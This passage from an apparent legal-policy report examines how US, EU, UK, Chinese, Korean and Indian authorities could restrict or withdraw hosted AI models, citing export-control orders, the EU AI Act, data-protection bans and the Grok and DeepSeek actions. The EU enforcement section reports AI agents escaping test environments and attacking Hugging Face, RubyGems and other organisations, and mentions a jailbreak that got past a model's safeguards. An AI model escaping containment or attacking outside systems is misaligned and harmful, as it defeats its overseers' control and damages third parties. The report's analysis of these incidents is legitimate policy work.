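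The object-code exception could even help Anthropic's foreign employees, because weights, like object code, are numbers that a machine runs and nobody can read. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 avoided this problem by listing the weights of advanced models as "technology". The Trump administration does not enforce that rule and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it.

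The other argument relies on a rule about software keys, the codes that let a customer use a program. Under this rule, which BIS added in December 2024, a key is controlled in the same way as the software it unlocks. The government could argue that credentials for a hosted model serve the same purpose. However, the rule refers throughout to software or hardware that the seller exports along with the key, and a customer of a hosted model never receives the software. A separate rule on passwords requires a licence only if handing over the password would lead to a release, so the government would still have to show that giving a customer access to a hosted model does so.

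If a court accepted that access is a release, the ruling would affect far more than Anthropic. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned customers that they might have to control their own systems too. A company whose internal software passes an Indian engineer's question to a controlled model could be making a deemed export, even if the engineer didn't choose the model or know the software was using it.

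Rozenshtein's theory about the model's answers avoids the problem of release, because a user plainly receives an answer. The EAR define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. If a foreign user asks for help with a controlled hacking tool and the model supplies the missing instructions, that answer might be controlled technology.

This theory is strongest when an answer is dangerous, but it supports a much narrower order than the one Lutnick issued. Most answers are recipes, emails and harmless code. The EAR also does not cover information that is already public, which would exclude much of what Amazon's researchers obtained, since some of their test code had publicly known flaws. Rozenshtein argues that to ban all foreign access, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest.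 Lutnick's letter instead named the two models as the controlled items and did not identify any item that their answers would help someone build.

Anthropic could also have claimed the exemption for published software and technology, which Harvard Law Review considers plausible. This defence seems weak, because Anthropic had sold access to Fable 5 without publishing its weights and had never offered Mythos 5 to the public. The exemption matters more for open-weight models, whose weights are generally outside the EAR.

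Rozenshtein called the legal basis for the June order "plausible", while Harvard Law Review called it "novel and uncertain". They differ partly because Rozenshtein wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter and had to guess which provisions it used. Even so, he doubted that remote use is an export. The government's argument is good for controlling the weights, fair for controlling certain answers, and weakest for controlling access, which is what it restricted. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded ECRA (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarises the complaint).

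### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

Congress was already considering a bill that would fill much of this gap. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS control "remote access" under ECRA, as it does exports, so BIS would no longer have to prove that a user had received anything.

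The *Remote Access Security Act* (Congressional Record, 2026) defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location, when the Commerce Secretary has determined that this use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition seems to include foreign persons inside the US, as long as they are away from the server.

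The bill's text covers any item under the department's jurisdiction, though its sponsors were thinking mainly of chips. Chinese companies that cannot legally buy the most advanced American processors can rent time on them in data centres elsewhere, and Representative Bill Huizenga told the House that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". Representative Michael Baumgartner's examples included access to "tools designed for offensive cyber operations", which is close to how officials saw Mythos 5. Baumgartner said the bill was about people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the definition the House passed has no such limit, so a Secretary could also apply it to allies.

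The bill would not by itself take any model offline. BIS would first have to write regulations. The department would have to keep two congressional committees informed but would not need their approval. The bill also would not help a provider work out which of its users were foreign.

Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act in December 2025 (Office of Sen. McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025)). It covers access through "cloud infrastructure", a term that IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* considers too narrowly defined. If the term covers only rented computing power, a hosted model might fall outside it. The Senate had not voted on the bill by 30 July 2026, when Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) gave it a meaningful chance of passing, perhaps as part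 of the annual defence bill. An earlier version had stalled in the Senate.

Opponents of the June order argue that the House would not have needed the bill to give BIS control over remote access if BIS already had it. Several of the bill's supporters agreed in the debate that existing law leaves a gap. This helps the case against the order only a little, because a court has to decide what Congress enacted in 2018, and a vote by one chamber eight years later is weak evidence of that.

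### Sanctions and controls on foreign technology

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) gives the president wider powers than the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes at least largely from outside the United States. The government can then forbid almost any dealing in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. According to the Harvard Law Review, the Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services, so IEEPA does not depend on whether access to a model is an export. A new sanctions order can take effect as soon as the president signs it.

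IEEPA's main weakness is an exception for "informational materials". Under the Berman Amendment, the president may not use IEEPA to regulate the import or export of information such as books, films and news. Legion LegalTech argued in its lawsuit that this exception covers a model's answers because they are text. In 2020 federal judges relied on IEEPA's exceptions when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. The government could answer that the Treasury protects only material that already exists when the parties make their deal, and a model writes its answer after the customer has paid. It is unclear which side would win.

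This exception also limits some controls under the EAR, although Harvard Law Review describes it as a limit that the EAR lack. In § 4817, the emerging-technology provision that Lutnick cited, Congress barred the Secretary from controlling technology that IEEPA exempts. The government would therefore face the same dispute over informational materials if it relied on that provision, but not if it relied only on the military-intelligence rule.

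Executive Order 13873, which President Trump issued under IEEPA in 2019, lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in information technology and services from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", such as China or Russia. The department used it in 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software to anyone in the United States.

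The order is a poor fit for Anthropic, an American company selling an American product. It would suit a Chinese company's hosted model much better, and could reach even a purely domestic customer of that company, such as a shop in Ohio that uses the model to answer emails. But the process is normally slow because the department has to investigate, notify the companies and consider their replies. In the Kaspersky case, it also gave existing customers about three months to find a replacement.

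### Wartime and defence-production powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defence, and require companies to fill defence orders ahead of other work. The government could use it to claim computing power or demand priority access to a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order relied on the act to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

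Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to obtain scarce supplies, so using it to switch off a model would reverse its purpose. An administration might argue that it was allocating a provider's computers to defence work, which would leave none for the public. But the Act restricts the president's power to control general distribution in the civilian market, and the government would have to explain why national defence needed those particular computers when its actual complaint was about the model running on them. Most of the Act also lapses unless Congress periodically renews it.

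Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closer to a direct shutdown power. After proclaiming a state or threat of war, the president may order the closing of "any facility or station for wire communication" in the United States. For radio, a proclaimed national emergency is enough. The law applies regardless of anyone's nationality and requires no prior hearing.

Congress had telegraph and telephone networks in mind, but its definition of wire communication includes the services and equipment that go with a transmission. A government lawyer could argue that this covers a server answering requests over the internet. A provider would reply that a data centre running a model processes information and does not merely carry it. No president has used the section to shut down an internet service, so it is unclear how a court would rule. Closing a data centre would also stop every model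 and program running there. A faulty safeguard in one chatbot is very unlikely to justify a proclamation of war.

### Consumer-protection law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, even if the customers are foreign. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC cannot order a company to stop immediately, so it has to ask a federal judge for a temporary order, which can take days, or bring its own case, which can take years. Companies have also agreed to drastic remedies in settlements. In 2021, for example, the photo company Everalbum agreed to delete facial-recognition models it had built from customers' pictures.

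This law fits cases where a company lies about its product or sells a chatbot that harms its users. It fits the dispute over Fable 5 less well, because the feared victims were third parties whose systems a hacker might attack. The FTC would have to argue that these third parties were also consumers who could not protect themselves.

States have similar laws, and some let private groups sue. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, as Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) announced. They filed in San Francisco Superior Court under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI,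 Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including the development of superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable ones. The plaintiffs quote warnings by the companies' executives that the technology could cause catastrophic harm.

The nonprofits want the judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from autonomously directing research into such systems (EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026)). The order would apparently leave today's models online. When the suit was first reported, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property, which is difficult when the main harm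 they fear has not happened. The suit matters more as a test of whether a state court will restrain AI development at all than as a way to respond to an emergency.

### Requests without a legal order

Officials can also just ask. In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects online banking and private messages. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, writes that the agency reportedly wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it, and that it made the request weeks before it became public. The concern was that unpublished discoveries by the companies' models could weaken widely used encryption.

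The companies published a joint statement on 5 December saying that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. The NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). It is therefore unclear exactly what the agency asked for and whether the companies would have taken the same steps anyway.

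The NSA's reported request concerned research, and no customer lost access to a model, but an official could ask a company to withdraw a model in the same way. The NSA has no general power to regulate AI companies and would not need one, because a company can legally stop its own service for any reason. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the agency's pressure to a secret regulatory regime.

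A request is more persuasive when the official can follow it with an order. Lutnick's letter came within hours of Anthropic's decision to leave its models running, and two weeks later OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 preview when asked. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could compel the next company to cooperate with its voluntary testing programme. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A company may comply to avoid another letter, even if a court would eventually have struck that letter down.

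### Which powers reach purely domestic use?

Suppose an American company runs an American model in Virginia for a customer in Texas who is a US citizen. Export controls do not apply, because BIS expressly excludes transfers of technology or software between people in the United States who are not foreign persons. The Remote Access Security Act would not change that. IEEPA requires a foreign interest, and Executive Order 13873 requires a foreign supplier. That leaves consumer-protection law, which requires the government to go to court, and the two older emergency laws, which nobody has used in this way. An informal request can end the customer's access immediately, but only if the company agrees.

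| Power | What triggers it | Who decides | Time to take effect | Purely domestic use of an American model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter under ECRA | Risk of military-intelligence use, or an identified emerging technology | Commerce Department | Immediate | No |
| Remote Access Security Act (not law by 30 July 2026) | Serious security or foreign-policy risk from a foreign person's remote use | Commerce Department | After new regulations | No |
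| Sanctions under IEEPA | Declared emergency over a largely foreign threat | President and Treasury | Same day | No |
| Executive Order 13873 | Risk from a foreign adversary's technology | Commerce Department | Usually months | No, but it reaches domestic use of an adversary's model |
| Defense Production Act | National defence need | President and agencies | Possibly days | Possibly, but Congress designed it to secure supplies |
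| Section 706 of the Communications Act | Proclaimed war or threat of war | President | Immediate after proclamation | Possibly, if a data centre counts as a wire facility |
| FTC Act | Unfair or deceptive practice | Federal judge, at the FTC's request | Days at best | Yes |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice | State judge | Usually weeks or longer | Yes |
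| Informal request | None | The company | As soon as it agrees | Yes |

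## What can governments outside the United States order?

Any government can try to keep a model out of its own territory, but only a government with power over the provider can readily stop the model everywhere. The United States had that power over Anthropic in June, so a US order ended a service in Stockholm. France could have ordered Anthropic to stop serving French customers, or told French internet carriers and app stores to cut the company off, but it could not have stopped servers in Virginia from serving a customer in Ohio.

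A country that hosts the servers has slightly more leverage. Sweden could order a data centre in Stockholm to switch off its copy of a model, but the provider could send the same requests to machines elsewhere. Few governments outside the United States have a leading developer under their jurisdiction. France has Mistral, and China has DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi. China could end its companies' hosted services worldwide, but it could not stop people from using the many models those companies have released as open weights.

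A government with a large market has some indirect influence abroad. A company that faces a ban in the European Union might fix its model for everyone, because running a separate European version costs money.

### The EU's route to withdrawing a model

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other firms build into their products. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) describes enforcement of the Act as a hybrid in which the European Commission supervises general-purpose models and national authorities handle most AI systems, the finished products that people use. Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk", for example to public security, must also evaluate those models and reduce the risks. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would almost certainly count as systemic-risk models.

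Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can start by asking a provider for its technical documentation and any other information the office needs to check compliance. The request must include a deadline.

If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under *Article 92* in the same European Commission edition, but it must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. A warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists can also prompt an evaluation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) sets out the detailed procedure. It allows the Commission's testers to demand the weights, the source code and access to the machines that host the model, and to tell the provider to switch off any logs that would record what they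 are testing.

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request, where "necessary and appropriate", that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A restriction could mean removing one function in Europe. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as keeping a product from reaching the market and recall as getting it back from customers or disabling it. For a hosted model, withdrawal and recall are much the same.

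The Commission does not have to take these steps in order. It can request that a provider reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious concern, but Article 93 sets no such condition for a withdrawal. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first, and Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, expects it usually would. If the provider offers during these talks to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

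Although Article 93 uses the word "request", the European Commission can fine a provider that refuses one. Under Article 101, the fine can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving a misleading answer or denying the Commission's testers access. None of these four articles lets the Commission order internet carriers to block a model, so a provider willing to risk the fine could keep its service running for a while.

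### How long the EU steps would take

The Act sets no overall timetable. According to a recital reproduced in Mishcon's *Article 94*, providers also have the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product checks. That law gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts against its product, unless the matter is too urgent to wait. If the provider then ignores a withdrawal request, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply before imposing a fine. With time for questions and an evaluation, the ordinary route would probably take months.

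A small staff will also slow it down. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers began.

The procedural regulation lets the Commission act faster. Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission may order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a "prima facie" finding, meaning that the initial evidence indicates the provider has broken the Act. In principle, this could happen within days.

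The Commission has not yet used this power, and a provider would have good arguments against it. A provider does not necessarily break the Act when one clever prompt gets past its safeguards, so a case like the Fable 5 jailbreak might not qualify. The power appears in the Commission's own procedural rules, which rest on two provisions about evaluations and fines. A provider could argue in court that the Commission cannot create an emergency power that Article 93 does not mention. Article 101 also does not list disobeying an interim measure as a ground for a fine, although the Commission could still fine the provider for the underlying breach.

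### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that does not answer risks a fine only after the Commission sends another request.

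In the most serious cases, AI agents attacked outside organisations. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three other organisations during tests. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

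The Commission has moved slowly since then. Four months after gaining its powers, it had not withdrawn a model. OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported the demand for information on 9 October. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission asked for more in November, including the number of incidents and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor. On 6 December it was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month.

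The European Commission may not have the power to order a withdrawal when a model escapes during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether the EU AI Act covers such escapes, and lawyers told reporters that the Act's research exemption excludes testing. For models already on sale, the Commission has a reasonable counterargument, because Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. An escape during a test is also evidence of how the same model might behave for customers. The argument is much weaker for a model that the company has never released.

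The Commission also has to learn of a danger before it can act. Providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the Act is unclear about how serious an incident has to be. In September researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the attack.

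### National action against dangerous AI systems

The European Commission's *Article 79* sets out a separate procedure for national authorities. If an authority has good reason to think that an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate the system. If the system breaks the EU AI Act, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does not, the authority can ban the system from its national market. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object, or 30 days if the system does something that the Act prohibits outright. If nobody objects, the ban counts as justified and the other member states must also restrict the system.

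This route can turn one country's ban into a European one, but it covers a narrow set of products. According to the recital in Springlex (2024), an online collection of EU law, it applies to high-risk systems, prohibited systems, and dangerous systems that break the transparency rules. The EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until late 2027 and 2028, so they are hard to break for now. The AI Office also has the power to supervise chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose makers built the underlying models. A national authority is therefore more likely to use Article 79 against a recruitment tool or a medical product than against Claude.

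### Data-protection bans

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has produced faster results. Article 58 lets a national data-protection authority ban a company from processing personal data, temporarily or permanently. A chatbot cannot serve people without processing their questions and account details, so a ban usually forces the company to leave the country or break the law. Italy used this power against ChatGPT in 2023. A company that defies such an order can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

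Under the GDPR, a company with a main European office deals mostly with the data protection authority in that country, called its lead authority. For OpenAI, this is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. In an emergency, Article 66 lets any other national authority immediately impose a measure in its own territory for up to three months without going through the lead authority. The authority that acted can then ask the European Data Protection Board, where all the national authorities sit, for an urgent decision, which the Board must make within two weeks.

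Norway, a country of five and a half million people, applies the GDPR without being an EU member. On 14 July 2023 its data protection authority issued an emergency measure temporarily banning Meta from using people's behaviour on Facebook and Instagram to target advertising at them. On 27 October the Board told Ireland to extend the ban to the whole European Economic Area.

The lead authority can act faster. In August 2024 the Irish commission asked the High Court in Dublin to stop the social network X from training its chatbot Grok on Europeans' public posts. X agreed within days to suspend the practice, and in September it made the commitment permanent. Grok stayed online because the case concerned training data.

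The GDPR is a weak tool in an AI emergency because the authority needs a privacy violation before it can act. A model that helps criminals attack a power grid may still handle its users' data properly. An authority could look for a violation in how the company trained the model, and the Board said in December 2024 that unlawful training could in some cases justify an order to delete the model. But such a case requires a long investigation and is poorly suited to responding to a cyberattack.

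### The United Kingdom

The UK has no law comparable to the AI Act. Its main tool against a website is the Online Safety Act 2023, under which the communications regulator, Ofcom, can ask a court for two kinds of order. A service restriction order requires other businesses, such as payment companies and advertisers, to stop working with an offending service. An access restriction order requires internet carriers or app stores to block it. Ofcom normally has to show that the service has broken its duties and is still breaking them. If the likely harm is too serious for the court to wait, it can issue an interim order on weaker evidence.

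Britain's Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, search engines and pornography sites, so it reaches some chatbots but not others. On 12 January 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into X, where users were posting sexualised images made by Grok. It did not investigate xAI, which runs Grok's standalone service. In February the British government promised to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Even with that change, the Act would be a poor fit for a model that helps hackers, because the duties mostly concern content that people see.

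Britain's data-protection regulator could also act. In October 2023 it threatened to stop Snap from processing data for its My AI chatbot. It dropped the case in May 2024 after Snap improved its risk assessment.

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets British ministers make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The regulations can prohibit activities and take effect immediately, but they lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers have never used this power, even during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, included a narrower power to direct data centres and other essential services when a cyber threat endangers national security. Ministers could use either power to close a data centre in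 Britain, but not to stop a model running on servers in the United States.

### China, South Korea and India

China's rules on generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose model produces illegal content must stop the content, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter to the authorities. If the provider refuses to correct a violation, or if the case is serious, officials can order it to suspend the service. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms, so the authorities already have a contact for their providers.

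The same rules let the national internet regulator have Chinese organisations take "technical measures" against foreign services, which in practice means blocking those services. In a crisis, China's Cybersecurity Law also lets officials temporarily restrict internet communications in a whole region, with the State Council's approval.

Chinese companies have also withdrawn a single feature rather than a whole model. During the national university entrance exams in June 2025, several leading chatbots stopped answering questions about photographs, so that students could not get help with a picture of the exam paper. The companies told users that the change was meant to keep the exams fair. They did not publish any government order, and it is unclear whether they received one.

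South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It lets the science ministry investigate companies and order them to stop or correct a violation, and it requires large foreign providers to appoint a representative in the country. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI or Google, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least a year. The country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, has stronger powers and has used them more.

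Section 69A of India's Information Technology Act lets the central government order carriers and platforms to block online content to protect national security, defence or public order. In an emergency, a senior official can issue the order without hearing from the company, and a committee must review it within 48 hours. Employees of a firm that disobeys can face up to seven years in prison. The government used this section in June 2020 to ban TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps.

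India chose a milder measure against Grok. On 2 January 2026 the technology ministry gave X 72 hours to report how it was dealing with obscene images. X risked losing its protection from liability for what its users post if it did not comply. It blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted more than 600 accounts, and Grok stayed online.

### The actions against DeepSeek and Grok

Governments in several countries have already cut off or restricted two well-known chatbots, DeepSeek and Grok. DeepSeek became popular worldwide in January 2025. Grok caused outrage a year later, when users found that it would turn photographs of women, and sometimes children, into sexualised images.

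| Action | Trigger | Time to act | What users lost | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy against DeepSeek, 30 January 2025 | DeepSeek denied that EU law applied to it | Two days after the regulator's questions | App downloads; the order covered all processing of Italians' data | No end date |
| South Korea and DeepSeek, 15 February 2025 | Doubts about where users' data went | 15 days after the regulator's questions | New app downloads | Downloads resumed on 28 April after DeepSeek changed its privacy terms |
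| Indonesia against Grok, 10 January 2026 | Sexualised images of real people | About two weeks after the images began to spread | Access to Grok | Conditional return on 1 February |
| Malaysia against Grok, 11 January 2026 | X relied mainly on users to report abuse | Eight days after the first formal notice | Access to Grok | Access restored on 23 January |
| Philippines against Grok, mid-January 2026 | Risk to children | Days after Indonesia and Malaysia | Access to Grok | Access restored about a week later |

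Italy could act quickly because DeepSeek had no office in the EU. The Italian regulator had no lead authority to consult and did not need the emergency procedure in Article 66. On 28 January it asked DeepSeek what data the company collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy, and the regulator called this answer completely insufficient. The app disappeared from Italian app stores the day before the order. The website reportedly remained available to at least some users, which is a common problem when an authority gives an order to a company with no staff or property in its country.

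South Korea's regulator only recommended a suspension, but it achieved more in practice. DeepSeek admitted that it had neglected Korean privacy law, appointed a local representative and suspended downloads. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website remained available to anyone. Over the next ten weeks, the regulator investigated and found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent, and had passed the text of users' questions to a company linked to ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Because the suspension was formally voluntary, DeepSeek had a reason to cooperate.

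In June 2025, after DeepSeek ignored a request to remove its app, Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google, which run the app stores, as illegal content. The two companies had to consider the report but did not have to accept it.

The three governments that blocked Grok cut off access to the service, which they could do without xAI's help. Indonesia and Malaysia already had rules and equipment for blocking websites, which they used mostly against pornography and gambling. They objected to one function, image editing, but a network block cannot easily stop that without blocking the rest of the chatbot. Grok also kept answering users on X, which the governments left open, and people could reach the blocked site by connecting through other countries.

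Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines all restored access to Grok after X or xAI promised new safeguards. It is hard to know how much the blocks contributed to those safeguards. X limited image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January, the day before Indonesia acted. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. By then, Britain had opened its investigation, and California and the European Commission were also pressing the company. The three governments could block Grok on their own networks, but they needed xAI to change the model.

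## Who can overturn a mistaken or politically motivated order?

A company that receives an "is informed" letter can apply for a licence, appeal within the Commerce Department, sue, or negotiate. Anthropic negotiated in June, and the government lifted the controls after 18 days. Applying for a licence or appealing would probably have achieved little. The presumption of denial made a licence unlikely. Appeals go to Kessler, the head of BIS, and an order stays in force during the appeal unless he suspends it. Anthropic would have had to ask him to overrule his boss, Lutnick, who had sent the letter.

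### What a court can review under ECRA

People harmed by a federal agency's decision can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. A judge then examines the agency's records and can cancel a decision that the agency failed to explain or that contradicts its own evidence. Congress exempted export-control decisions from this kind of review in 50 U.S.C. § 4821, so a judge cannot strike down a BIS letter merely because its reasoning is poor. The main objections to the June order, which were about the weakness of the government's evidence, are therefore not grounds for overturning it under the APA.

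A company can still argue that BIS exceeded the powers Congress gave it, or that it violated the Constitution. The first argument is hard to win, and the Supreme Court said in 2025 that such claims rarely succeed. In 2020, BIS put Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labour. The company argued that ECRA did not allow blacklisting on human-rights grounds. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the listing because the company had not shown a clear and obvious breach of the statute.

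This standard weakens the argument that using a hosted model is not an export. Even if that is the better reading of the law, BIS might win by showing that its own reading is not plainly wrong. A lawsuit may be stronger if it focuses on the steps that BIS seems to have skipped under § 4817, the emerging-technology provision, because Congress spelled those steps out.

### The Legion lawsuit and the House letter

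Legion LegalTech, a customer that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued over the June order. The company is American and based in San Jose, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction to block it while the case continued. Besides its claims under ECRA and IEEPA, it argued that the order violated the APA, MLex reported. ECRA's exemption from the APA would have been a direct obstacle to that argument.

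Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", and argued that a company could never regain competitive ground lost during a suspension. Legion's competitors had also lost Fable 5, which weakens the second argument. Anthropic did not join the suit, and told reporters it was "grateful to the administration for their ongoing partnership".

Legion dropped the case after the government restored access, so the court never decided whether the order was lawful. Judges normally dismiss a challenge to an order that is no longer in effect. They make an exception for short-lived actions that are likely to recur, but Legion would have had to show that it could reasonably expect to face the same kind of order again. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that companies building on American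 AI still faced "arbitrary disruption".

Congress also failed to get a full explanation. It is unclear whether Lutnick replied in writing to the four House members who had asked for the order's legal basis, and Kessler's testimony in July dealt with only some of the same issues. Individual members cannot force a department to answer, and a committee usually needs the majority party's support to issue a subpoena.

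### The WeChat and TikTok injunctions of 2020

Judges have quickly blocked technology bans before. In August 2020 President Trump issued orders under IEEPA against two Chinese-owned apps, TikTok and the messaging service WeChat. The Commerce Department planned to remove both from American app stores on 20 September.

A group of WeChat users sued, and Judge Laurel Beeler in San Francisco blocked the ban the day before it was due to begin. She found that it raised serious free speech questions because many Chinese Americans had no real substitute for WeChat for talking to family and friends. The government had general evidence of a threat from China but little evidence that banning the app for everyone would address it. Beeler noted that the government could have taken narrower steps, such as keeping WeChat off official devices.

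Judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the TikTok restrictions on a different ground, IEEPA's exceptions for information and personal communication. President Biden revoked both orders in June 2021.

These cases are only a limited guide to the June order. Unlike ECRA, IEEPA has no exemption from the APA, so the judges could examine the government's reasons more fully. The government had also announced the bans about six weeks in advance, so opponents had time to reach a judge while the apps still worked. TikTok got its first injunction nine days after suing. Even if a lawsuit against Lutnick's letter had moved that fast, Fable 5 would have been offline for more than a week.

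WeChat users also had a stronger free-speech claim than most Fable 5 users, who could switch to Opus 4.8. Such claims can fail even when the service is popular. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. Congress passed that law after reviewing the security evidence, whereas the June order was one department's decision.

### Is a model protected speech?

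The First Amendment restricts the government's power to suppress speech, especially through a "prior restraint", an order that forbids speech before it happens. The closest precedent for treating an export control as a prior restraint is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the government said he needed an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and the rules provided no prompt court review. The court later withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the ruling is not binding.

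Lutnick's letter had similar defects, but the court in *Bernstein* relied on the fact that programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas, and nobody reads a model's weights that way. Anthropic would do better to argue that a model's answers are speech and that training a model resembles editing a publication. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida was not ready to accept a similar argument in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, but she left the question open.

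Users could argue that they have a right to receive information, which the Supreme Court has recognised even for foreign political mail. But the order did not formally stop Americans from using Fable 5, so the government would say that Anthropic had cut them off. Foreigners abroad generally have no First Amendment rights. The best plaintiff might be a foreign engineer living in Boston, who has free-speech rights and whom the order covered directly.

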